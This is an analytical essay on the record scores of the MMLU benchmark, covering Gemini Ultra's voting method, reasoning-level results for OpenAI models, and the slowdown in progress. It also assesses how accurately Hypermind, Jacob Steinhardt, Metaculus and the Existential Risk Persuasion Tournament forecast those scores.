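To get its 90.04%, Google had the model answer each question 32 times, writing a separate chain of thought each time. If enough of the answers agreed, Google used that answer. Otherwise, it discarded all 32 and used the answer the model gave without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using MMLU's validation questions.

With a hypothetical threshold of 20 votes, the answer is B if 26 chains end in B. If the votes split 12, 9, 7 and 4, the model's direct answer counts instead, even if it is the option with four votes. Over the whole test, the model writes about 450,000 chains of thought.

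Google compared three models with and without this procedure.

| Model | Five-shot | With the vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% | 6.3 |
| Gemini Pro (8 chains) | 71.8% | 79.13% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% | 0.9 |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in one column and trails by almost the same amount in the other. Its gain of 0.9 points between the columns is hard to interpret because the model changed as well as the method. OpenAI measured the 86.4% on its base model, whereas Google measured the 87.29% on the version OpenAI was selling in November 2023.

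Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, which is only about six correct answers more than 90% and about 34 more than the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. The model's chains of thought were sampled randomly, so a second run could easily have ended below 90%. Google presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to reach the level of human experts on MMLU. The published numbers support the claim, but it depends on the voting procedure and on an expert score that was partly a guess.

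For a question about whether any model would pass 90% by the end of 2023, the prompting method alone would have decided the answer.

### Why five-shot scores disappeared

OpenAI moved away from five-shot prompts before it released a reasoning model. *simple-evals* calls these prompts "carryovers from evaluating base models", since a model trained to follow instructions can be told to solve the problem. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o with a short instruction and no examples, and let them write out a chain of thought.

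After reasoning models arrived, the best scores no longer came from the five-shot form of the test. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024, having trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model reasons whether or not the prompt asks it to, so there is no natural way to measure its score without reasoning.

Developers now choose a different setting, the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results at three reasoning levels for two models that anyone can download, and *simple-evals* does the same for several others.

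| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| o3-mini | 84.9% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

More reasoning raised the open models' MMLU scores by four or five points and o3's by only half a point. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, the same change raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 50.4% to 92.5%. More reasoning evidently helps much less on MMLU, as one would expect of a test that mostly measures knowledge.

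Reasoning models did not always score higher than other models in *simple-evals*. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, matched o1-preview's 90.8%. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 86.9%, below the 88.7% of GPT-4o's August 2024 version, although o3-mini was far better at mathematics. Training models to reason probably contributed to the records of 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that separates its effect from those of a better base model and better data.

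### Where the record flattened

Dividing each gain by the time it took gives the speed of the record. The months are rounded.

| Step | Gain in points | Months | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA to Gopher | 11.1 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Gopher to Chinchilla | 7.5 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Chinchilla to Flan-PaLM | 7.7 | 7 | 1.1 |
| Flan-PaLM to GPT-4 | 11.2 | 5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra | 3.6 | 9 | 0.4 |
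| Gemini Ultra to o3 | 3.3 | 16 | 0.2 |

The record rose by about 1.8 points a month from Gopher to GPT-4 in March 2023, but by less than 0.3 points a month from GPT-4 to o3. No five-shot score in the table is higher than GPT-4's, so all of the later gain comes from scores obtained with other methods.

The rate for any single step depends heavily on when one company happened to release one model. GPT-4 had no close rival for most of 2023. In Google's December 2023 comparison, the next best models from other developers were Inflection-2 at 79.6% and Claude 2 at 78.5%, and Google's own PaLM 2 had 78.4%. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months later, the record at the end of June 2023 would probably have been about eight points lower.

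Scores flattened mostly because the models had few MMLU questions left to improve on, though they were still improving quickly. Between GPT-4o's August 2024 version and o3, the MMLU score rose by 4.6 points, while the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 30 points, from 53.1% to 83.4%.

Because some questions are flawed, the effective ceiling is about 96%. GPT-4 scored 9.6 points below that ceiling, Gemini Ultra 6.0 and o3 2.7. The gap between the best score and the ceiling shrank by about 5% a month both before and after Gemini Ultra. If the ceiling were 97%, the gap would have shrunk by 4.6% a month before Gemini Ultra and 3.9% after. That is still a much milder slowdown than the fall in the best score's monthly gain from 0.4 to 0.2 points.

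### The highest score and the end of routine reporting

The highest well-documented score is o3's 93.4%. OpenAI has published two figures for the model that differ by a tenth of a point, which is some reassurance, though neither is independent. The figures for o4-mini, a smaller model, agree less well. It has 90.3% at its highest setting in *simple-evals* but 93.0% on OpenAI's product page. The difference is about 380 questions, and neither page explains it.

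Newer models may well be able to beat the record of 93.4%, but only scores that developers have reported count.

Developers stopped reporting MMLU gradually. In April 2025, OpenAI still advertised the smallest GPT-4.1 model's score of 80.1% in its launch post. In July, the company announced that it would add no new models to *simple-evals*, which ended its most regular series of MMLU scores. (A footnote to the *simple-evals* table calls two other tests, MGSM and DROP, saturated, but not MMLU.) In August, the gpt-oss model card still listed MMLU among four "canonical" tests of knowledge and reasoning.

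By then OpenAI was using the test mainly to show what small or freely available models could do. That makes sense, because a model that scores 80% or 85% still has room to improve, and buyers can compare its score with o3's to see how much performance they give up.

In 2026, researchers who audit benchmarks still use MMLU, and the developers of Jais 3 used an Arabic version. These uses add nothing to the record of best scores on the English version, and neither does Inspect Evals' small trial of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

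Scores on MMLU-Pro, MMMU and MMMLU don't belong in this series, but the similar names make them easy to include by mistake. MMMU is a test with images, on which Gemini Ultra scored 62.4%. MMMLU is MMLU professionally translated into 14 other languages. On MMMLU, o3 averages 88.8%, with 91.2% in Italian and 78.0% in Yoruba. A reader who mistook that average for an English MMLU score would conclude that o3 had never passed 90%.

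## Forecasts by paid forecasters, a public crowd and one researcher

In July 2022, when the record was Chinchilla's 67.5%, there were at least three public forecasts of the best MMLU score by the end of June 2023. The median forecasts were 72.5% from Hypermind's paid forecasters, 82% from Jacob Steinhardt and about 83% from the unpaid crowd on Metaculus. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, which was 14 points above the paid forecasters' median and three or four above the crowd's, although all the forecasters could read the same papers.

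### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's research group commissioned six questions about AI from Hypermind in 2021. Two were geopolitical and four were about future capabilities, according to *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), the August post on Steinhardt's blog, Bounded Regret, that presented the first results. The four capability questions each covered one benchmark: MMLU, MATH, a video-recognition test called Something Something v2, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the model. For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution for every June from 2022 to 2025. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, paid Hypermind for the contest.

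The $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark, divided among 60 to 70 participants, comes to about $80 per person, or $20 per yearly forecast. Accurate forecasters earned more than this under the scoring rule, but $20 is little incentive to spend days reading about language models.

The forecasters' median of 57.1% for MMLU in June 2022 was ten points too low. Their forecasts were 2.3 points too low on the video test and 3.8 points too high on the altered images. MMLU and MATH were the two benchmarks on which the result fell outside their 90% interval.

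The forecasters expected a gain of about 8 points on MMLU in ten months, starting from UnifiedQA's 48.9%. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes the forecast as a rise from GPT-3's 44%, but UnifiedQA's score is a fairer baseline. The record had not moved for almost a year, so the forecast might have looked bold in August 2021.

DeepMind then published two records in four months. The first, Gopher's 60.0% in December 2021, was already 3 points above the median forecast. If DeepMind had published the second, Chinchilla, in July instead of March, the forecast would have looked respectable. Hypermind's interval should have been wide enough to allow for that kind of luck in timing.

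The forecasters could revise their numbers for 2023 until 14 August 2022. By then they knew the first year's result, and the record had risen by 18.6 points since the contest began. Their mid-July median of 72.5% was only 5 points above the record. Steinhardt published his own forecast that month and wrote that 72.5% looked too low, because a single model combining two published advances would already score about 74%. Hypermind's forecasters had four weeks to respond, but at the deadline their distribution still gave almost no probability to a score as high as 86.4%. Flan-PaLM passed the July median in October, five months before GPT-4.

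### Why the paid forecasters were so far off

The forecasts were too narrow partly because Hypermind's website limited the width of the distributions forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, wrote in his notes on the MMLU question, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread). He later estimated a 40% chance that, without this limit, his 90% interval for 2022 would have included the result.

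A rough calculation shows how much width he would have needed. In a bell-shaped distribution, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median. For an interval centred on 57.1% to reach 67.5%, the standard deviation has to be at least

(67.5 − 57.1) / 1.645 ≈ 6.3 points

For 2023 the same calculation gives (86.4 − 72.5) / 1.645, or about 8.4 points. With any cap below these values, a forecaster who shared the crowd's median would have had an interval that excluded the result.

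But the cap doesn't explain why the medians were so low, because forecasters could centre their curves wherever they liked. It might even have given them a reason to aim higher. The record can't fall, so a sensible forecaster's beliefs have a short tail below the median and a long one above it. Suppose someone thinks that 54%, 57% and 69% are equally likely. Their median is 57%, but if they have to enter a narrow bell curve and are paid according to a logarithmic scoring rule, they do best to centre it on the mean, 60%. This is because the expected penalty grows with the average squared distance from the centre, which is smallest at the mean. It is less certain that Hypermind's exact rule had this effect.

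Another participant recalled that the site plotted the current scores and guessed that this anchored uninformed forecasters, keeping their estimates too close to those scores. The 2022 numbers fit this idea better than the 2021 ones. In 2021 the crowd predicted a sizeable jump even though the record had not been rising, whereas in 2022 it predicted a gain about a quarter as large as the one that had just occurred. But nobody tested the idea by hiding the current score from half of the forecasters. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd also knew the current record, and it held their estimates down much less.

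The same participant asked whether the 2023 forecast included old entries that nobody had updated. Old entries can't explain the first miss, because every entry was new then. They could explain part of the second. Suppose they had 30% of the weight and were all below 67.5%. The crowd's median of 72.5% would then be only the 29th percentile of the updated entries (20 of the remaining 70 percentage points), whose median would be higher. But old entries don't explain why the crowd thought 86.4% so unlikely. If the crowd's overall probability of a score that high was 1% and the old entries' was zero, the updated entries' was still only 1.4%.

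Steinhardt later said that the forecasters Hypermind recruited had not seemed very good at AI questions, or else had not tried hard enough. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, but people could sign up to compete for the money without being superforecasters.

General forecasting skill doesn't seem to have been enough. Lifland was first on the overall leaderboard of another forecasting platform, INFER, and followed AI closely, but he finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 ranking after missing badly on both MMLU and MATH. He later thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. He also thought he had given too little weight to how quickly models had come to do well on earlier language tests such as SuperGLUE.

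In 2022, Steinhardt considered whether low pay, the interface or the forecasters' skill explained why the forecasts were too low, but argued that progress had still been surprising. He himself had thought the 2021 forecasts for MMLU and MATH were high. He also believed that he expected faster progress than most machine-learning researchers, so they would probably have done even worse. He had paid Samotsvety, a respected group of forecasters with an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast using a tool without Hypermind's limits. That forecast was also too low, though it was for MATH rather than MMLU.

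For June 2022 this is fairly convincing, since no known forecast came close. The claim about other researchers is weaker. Planned Obsolescence looked for advance predictions by researchers other than Steinhardt and found none, so the claim depends on his impression of his colleagues.

The reply does not work for June 2023, because Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had a month's less information than Hypermind's forecasters and still came within five points of the actual score. The most likely explanation for Hypermind's second miss is that too few of its paid forecasters were following the research, and the pay gave them little reason to start.

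### How Steinhardt reached 82%

Steinhardt made his forecast in a one-hour meeting with his research group. They listed considerations, looked up numbers, wrote down first guesses, discussed them and revised them. He published the result, dated 17 July 2022, with the reasoning, so readers can check each step.

He began with the past speed of the record, counting only scores from models that had not been fine-tuned on MMLU.

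| Period | Gain in points | Months, by his count | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 to December 2021 | 16.1 | 17 | 0.9 |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 11.1 | 14 | 0.8 |
| December 2021 to March 2022 | 7.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The answer depends heavily on the period, and Steinhardt settled on about 1.2 points a month. The whole stretch from GPT-3 to Chinchilla gives the same figure, 23.6 points in 20 months. Progress on a new benchmark often starts with a burst and then slows, but he thought MMLU was already past its burst. He therefore assumed only a mild slowdown, to 75% of the earlier speed, which gives

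0.75 × 1.2 × 12 = 10.8 points over the next year.

He then looked for gains that were available but that nobody had put together. Google had just announced Minerva, a version of its PaLM model with extra training on mathematical and technical text. Minerva scored 75.0% on the STEM subjects of MMLU, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. These make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model with Minerva's STEM score and Chinchilla's score on everything else would gain

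(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and reach 74.2%. Steinhardt put the chance of someone building such a model at about 65%. It wasn't certain, because Google owned PaLM and DeepMind owned Chinchilla, and at least one of them would have to train a new model.

More than half of the 6.7 points came from how Google tested Minerva. The 75.0% comes from a majority vote, in which the model answers each question many times and its most common answer counts. With a single answer per question, Minerva scored 63.9%, which would have added 3.0 points to the overall score. The calculation also gives every subject equal weight. If the score were weighted by number of questions, STEM would probably count for less than a third of it.

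Steinhardt expected about 5 further points from other improvements, including 3 from continued work on science and mathematics. The group also considered calculators, better chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval, which lets a model look up facts in a collection of documents. They estimated a 20% chance that retrieval would advance significantly and that someone would use the advance on MMLU. Together, these gains would bring the best score to 79.2%.

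Next he estimated the chance that no new leading model would appear. He counted six important language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the probability of a year without any is

e^(−1.7) ≈ 0.18

In that case he expected the record to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%. His estimate of the chance of a year without such a paper depends heavily on the assumed rate of publication. Three of the six papers had appeared between December 2021 and April 2022, and a rate of three a year would have cut that chance to 5%. The arrival of a new model was also less uncertain for some people than for others. One participant in the Hypermind contest did not forecast on the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

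Steinhardt used his judgement to combine all this into a median of 83%, then lowered it slightly to allow for a year without progress.

| Percentile | Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023 |
|---|---|
| 18th | 74% |
| 25th | 77% |
| 50th | 82% |
| 75th | 89% |

The result, 86.4%, was at the 66th percentile of this distribution.

Steinhardt added the trend to the hypothetical 74.2% instead of the actual record of 67.5%. This probably counts some progress twice, since the past trend already includes gains from researchers putting known ideas together. Adding 10.8 points for a year with a slowdown gave him 85%, and his figure without a slowdown was 89%. Starting from the actual record, the trend would have given 78.3% with a slowdown and 81.9% without one, and the list of improvements would have given 79.2%. A median of about 79% would have followed more naturally, but it would have been further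 from the result.

### Which of his reasons held

In 2023 Steinhardt went back over his reasons one by one to see whether he had been right for the right reasons.

| Consideration | His view in July 2022 | Outcome by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General improvements to language models | Main source of gains | GPT-4 set the record with an ordinary five-shot prompt |
| Speed of progress | 0.9 points a month | 1.6 points a month |
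| Chinchilla's and Minerva's strengths in one model | 65% likely | Unclear, as OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training |
| Further work on science and mathematics | 3 points | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Better chain-of-thought prompting | Some gain | Played no part in the record score |
| Retrieval | 20% likely | Played no part in the record score |
| No new leading model | 18% likely | Two new records, from Flan-PaLM and GPT-4 |

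He rated his reasoning on MMLU as fairly good. He had correctly predicted that the gains would come from better general-purpose models, with little work aimed at MMLU, though he thought he had slightly underestimated the effect of scale. He counted chain-of-thought prompting as a near miss, because the methods existed and worked on other tests, but nobody had formally reported an MMLU score with them. Chain-of-thought prompting would probably have made little difference, since Google later got only 87.29% when it used its own voting procedure with a version of GPT-4.

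His rating seems a little generous. His list of specific improvements brought his forecast only to 79.2%, and most of them either did not contribute to the record or cannot be checked. His median came close to the result because of the trend line, which he applied to a starting point that no model had reached. The slowdown he expected came a year late. The record rose by 18.9 points in the year to June 2023 and by less than 4 in the year after.

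Steinhardt also drew lessons, mostly from his MATH forecast, that apply to MMLU. He had estimated the effect of larger models while holding training data constant, although developers usually increase both. He had forgotten that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. He also warned that companies may use unpublished techniques in training, and that an obvious improvement may go unused because nobody gets around to it.

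### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus opened its questions after the first Hypermind result, to see how forecasts would change. The background to the Metaculus question mentions the paid forecasters' miss, so Metaculus users were clearly warned from the start against forecasting too cautiously. Hypermind's forecasters had received the same warning.

In July 2022, the crowd's median forecasts of the best MMLU score were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. The median for 2023 was 83%, according to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, the post in which Steinhardt gave his own forecast. The table compares these medians with the other forecasts, using Gemini Ultra's 90.04% and o3's 93.3% as the best known scores for 2024 and 2025.

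| Forecaster | When | Target date | Median | Best score | Shortfall of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 |
| Hypermind | July 2022 | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | June 2023 | 82% | 86.4% | 4.4 |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2023 | 83% | 86.4% | 3.4 |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2024 | 88% | 90.04% | 2.0 |
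| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2025 | 93% | 93.3% | 0.3 |
| Metaculus | August 2023 | June 2024 | 90.2% | 90.04% | −0.2 |

The crowd's forecast was 3.4 points too low for 2023 but only 0.3 points too low for 2025, although forecasts usually get worse further into the future. The 2025 forecast was so close partly because two errors cancelled out. The crowd started too low, then expected the record to rise by 10 points in two years, when it rose by 6.9. The forecast is still impressive. Steinhardt put an exclamation mark after the 93% because one model would then match specialists across a wide range of written exams. Nobody had yet estimated how many of MMLU's questions were flawed, and 93% is only about three points below the ceiling set by those flaws.

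The successes of the three July 2022 forecasts are linked, because GPT-4's jump raised the result for every later year. If OpenAI had held the model back, all three forecasts might have been too high. The August 2023 median is better evidence of skill than it looks. The crowd expected the record, then 86.4%, to rise by nearly 4 points in eleven months. It rose by 3.6, after rising five times as much in the previous year.

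Two other Metaculus questions about MMLU are less useful for judging accuracy. The older one is about when AI will achieve "competency" on the test, and Metaculus has shown medians of January 2026 and 18 August 2025 at different times. The August date came from 85 forecasters, who put half of the probability between October 2024 and September 2026. These dates are hard to compare with forecasts of the best score, because they depend on what counts as competency. An average of 90% became attainable in 2023, but a model might never score 90% in every subject without cheating, because so many of the virology questions are flawed. A model that answered all of the sound questions correctly and matched the answer key on the flawed ones as often as GPT-4o did would score only 64% in virology.

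The other question, *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023), opened on 18 March 2023, within days of GPT-4's release. The median forecast from 64 forecasters was 26 May 2025, but Metaculus annulled the question on 7 September 2025, so there is no result to compare with the forecast. The wording would have been awkward anyway, because a developer could have beaten GPT-4 by a wide margin without publishing a few-shot score.

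### Ranking the forecasters

In 2023 Steinhardt ranked all the forecasters he could find, judging their forecasts for MMLU and MATH together. He put Metaculus first and himself slightly behind. The AI experts from a large 2022 forecasting tournament came third, that tournament's superforecasters fourth, and Hypermind last.

Metaculus, Steinhardt and Hypermind had all forecast the score for June 2023, so the evidence for the top and bottom of this ranking is reasonably direct. Steinhardt was judging his own work, but he had published his forecasts in advance and GPT-4's score was public. He acknowledged that two benchmarks in one year are a small sample.

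The evidence for the middle is much weaker. The tournament's organisers had asked about 2024 and 2030, so there was no result yet. Steinhardt instead used the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 and checked how much probability it gave to scores above each group's 95th percentile. If a group is well calibrated, that probability should be about 5%. For MMLU in 2024 it was about 30% for the experts and 50% for the superforecasters. Using Metaculus was sensible because its crowd had an extra year of information, but the comparison measures how far each group was from Metaculus, not from the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Those questions also covered subjects such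 as pandemics and nuclear war, so the experts may still have been more accurate on AI benchmarks.

A larger sample also gives reason for caution about Metaculus. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament of 111 questions about AI progress, with prize money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. For each question he recorded the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which the result fell. If the forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The percentiles for all 69 questions together were consistent with that, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these opposite errors offset each other in the total.

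The medians for MMLU fit this pattern, since the crowd's were slightly too low for 2023 and 2024. But Prieto warns against reading too much into the contrast between benchmark questions and the others. The computing questions, for instance, were partly about supercomputers that mostly run simulations and have little to do with AI. He also notes that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

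Accuracy in the tournament was modest. Prieto used a logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole allowed range. The crowd averaged 0.70 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, and did worse than an even spread on about 30% of the questions. One bad miss was on COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures. About four months before the deadline in June 2021, the crowd put half of its probability between 57.32 and 57.61, in effect predicting no change. The result was 58.70. The miss was only about 1.3 points, but it scored badly because the crowd had put very little probability on a new record.

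More participants might not have helped, since Prieto found no link between crowd size and accuracy among questions with 25 to 100 forecasters. In an earlier and smaller series of AI questions on Metaculus, a selected group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on the same scale. Those questions may have been easier, and only 11 were numerical, but the difference fits the Hypermind result, where dozens of participants did worse than one research group with an hour to spend.

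## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts

In the summer of 2022, while Hypermind's forecasters were revising their numbers, a different group forecast MMLU scores as a small part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, ran the tournament from June to October with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers.

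The tournament was mainly about disasters by 2100. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Nobody can check these numbers for decades, so the organisers added dozens of shorter-run questions, partly to find out whether the better short-run forecasters tended to give the higher or the lower estimates. One asked for the best MMLU score in 2024 and in 2030.

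### How the tournament worked

Participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams, over four stages. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments. Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good rationales, especially ones that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will answer. A question about 2024 doesn't need reciprocal scoring, because the real answer arrives soon enough to score the forecasts against it.

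The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into a shared view. Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, points out that this did not happen in most risk categories. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions too distant for any result to embarrass them. If so, this bias should have affected the MMLU forecast for 2024 less than the forecasts for 2100.

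The median date was in July for initial forecasts and in October for final ones. Flan-PaLM broke Chinchilla's record in October, the month the tournament closed, so only participants who updated late could have taken that into account. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed, and GPT-4 came out after that.

The team arguments that Hadshar collected were about when advanced AI would arrive, but several also apply to MMLU. Some participants pointed out that language models had recently progressed faster than predicted, and thought that scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its size, data or training compute, might continue to hold. Others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past, and that further progress might need new breakthroughs. Teams also discussed whether wars would set off an AI arms race and whether we live in a simulation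 that makes general AI impossible, but these questions are of little help in forecasting an MMLU score two years ahead.

*AI forecasting two years in* quotes a participant who, in a rationale about the MATH benchmark, took Hypermind's first miss as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

### What each group expected for 2024

*AI forecasting two years in* reports that the superforecasters' and domain experts' median forecasts for 2024 were both below 90.2%, the Metaculus crowd's forecast in August 2023. That crowd gave a 50% chance to a result above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so the percentile must have been close to 90.2%. The superforecasters therefore gave only about a 1 in 20 chance that any model would score much above 90% by 2024.

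The AI experts' median and 95th percentile were both higher than the superforecasters'. The experts' median was also closer to their 95th percentile, so the two groups must have differed more in their medians than in their 95th percentiles.

### How a distribution becomes a single probability

The Forecasting Research Institute scored these forecasts in 2025. According to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the experts had given the MMLU outcome a probability of 25%, and the superforecasters had given it 7.2%.

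An exact score such as 90.04% has almost no probability in anyone's forecast, so these figures have to refer to a range. The natural choice is every score at least as high as the result. Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile is 86% and their 95th percentile is 92%. If the probability between those points is spread evenly, a result of 90.04% falls at percentile

75 + 20 × (90.04 − 86) / (92 − 86) ≈ 88.5

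and the forecaster gave about 11.5% to a score that high or higher.

The institute's post gives the two probabilities but not the score that resolved the question. Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, the best known score in mid-2024, fits them well. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance to scores above roughly 90.2%, so an outcome they gave 7.2% should be slightly below that score. They would have given less than 5% to o1's 91.8%, the record at the end of 2024. GPT-4's five-shot 86.4% would fit only if they had given barely 2% to the whole range from 86.4% to 90.2%. This inference is uncertain because the 90.2% is an estimate of their 95th percentile, and the institute may have combined the individual forecasts differently.

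On this reading, neither group failed as badly as Hypermind's forecasters. The superforecasters gave a 7.2% probability to a result at least as high as the actual one, which puts it just inside their 90% interval. The result was at about the 75th percentile of the experts' forecast, which is unremarkable.

The stronger evidence against the superforecasters is that their forecasts were also too low on the tournament's other AI benchmarks. Over many benchmark questions, the probability that a well-calibrated forecaster gives to scores at or above the actual result should average about 50%. Across MMLU, two mathematics questions and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, it averaged 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. Both groups expected too little progress, although the four errors were not independent, since better general-purpose models raised the scores on several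 tests at once.

The measure also favours high guesses. A forecaster who was certain that the best score would be 99% would have given a 100% probability to a score of at least 90.04%, despite being wrong by about nine points. The two figures show that the experts underestimated progress less than the superforecasters did, but a full comparison of accuracy would also have to penalise forecasts for giving probability to scores that were too high.

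### Equally accurate overall, and no better than simple rules

On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the best and worst participant groups was not statistically significant, at 0.18 standard deviations, or the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th on a bell curve. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

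The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. On these questions, as on the AI benchmarks, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, so this may be a coincidence and not a general habit of specialists.

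Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change from the current value and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this result partly to the mix of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

For example, in an invented set of ten yes-or-no questions, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Nine questions are about rare disasters, none of which happens. A sensible forecaster gives each a 5% chance and gets a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025 per question, while the no-change rule gives 0% and gets no penalty. The tenth question, set in mid-2022, is whether the best MMLU score will pass 80% within two years, which it does. The forecaster's answer of 60% gets a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16, while the rule's 0%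 gets the maximum penalty of 1.

| | Forecaster | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on nine rare events | 0.02 | 0 |
| Penalty on MMLU | 0.16 | 1 |
| Total penalty | 0.18 | 1 |
| Questions on which it did better | 1 | 9 |

The rule scores better on nine questions out of ten, but its total penalty is still by far the larger. Its apparent performance therefore depends on the choice of questions and on how heavily the scoring weighs one very large error against many tiny ones.

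On the MMLU question, the no-change rule would have forecast 67.5%, the mid-2022 record, which is 22.5 points below Gemini Ultra's score. Starting from Flan-PaLM's 75.2% instead, it would still have been nearly 15 points too low. Extending the trend would have come closer. The record rose by 1.2 points a month from GPT-3 to Chinchilla, and at that rate it would have reached 96.3% by mid-2024, about six points too high.

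Individual participants did poorly partly because their forecasts were noisy. The institute pooled the forecasts by taking the median, which improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not clearly beat the trend. Pooling works because errors in opposite directions cancel, so it can't do much for a question like MMLU, where most forecasts were too low.

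### What a handful of experts can show

Very few AI specialists answered the tournament's AI questions. On the two questions for which Hadshar gives numbers, there were 5 to 9 specialists and 27 to 34 superforecasters. If the numbers for MMLU were similar, one person could have changed the experts' result. For example, if four experts gave 13% and a fifth gave 73%, their average would be the reported 25%. Without the fifth expert, it would be 13%, not very far from the superforecasters' 7.2%.

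The Hypermind participant who already knew GPT-4's result was also in this tournament, and he skipped the MMLU question in both. Someone else with the same knowledge could easily have answered it, which would have made the experts look like better forecasters than they were.

Discussion also affected the two groups differently. The spread of the superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. On whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42% and the experts' roughly tripled. This difference between the groups may be another result of the small numbers, because with five experts, one or two people changing their minds would be enough to cause it.

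The participants weren't typical of their professions either. They had volunteered for months of work on existential risk, and researchers who think AI progress is slow or the subject is silly were presumably less likely to sign up. Steinhardt had expected AI experts to do worse than other forecasters. In *AI forecasting two years in* he suggests two reasons why those in the tournament did not: experts who register forecasts are more likely to be right, and people put more effort into a written forecast with some money attached than into a hallway conversation. Both are plausible, and both make it hard to generalise from these experts to the rest of the field.

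The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Hadshar noted in 2023 that there was little evidence that this superiority extends to technical fields such as AI, and the MMLU result gives no reason to assume that it does.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The tournament's data therefore don't support the conclusion that the experts, who forecast MMLU scores more accurately, are also more likely to be right about the dangers of AI.

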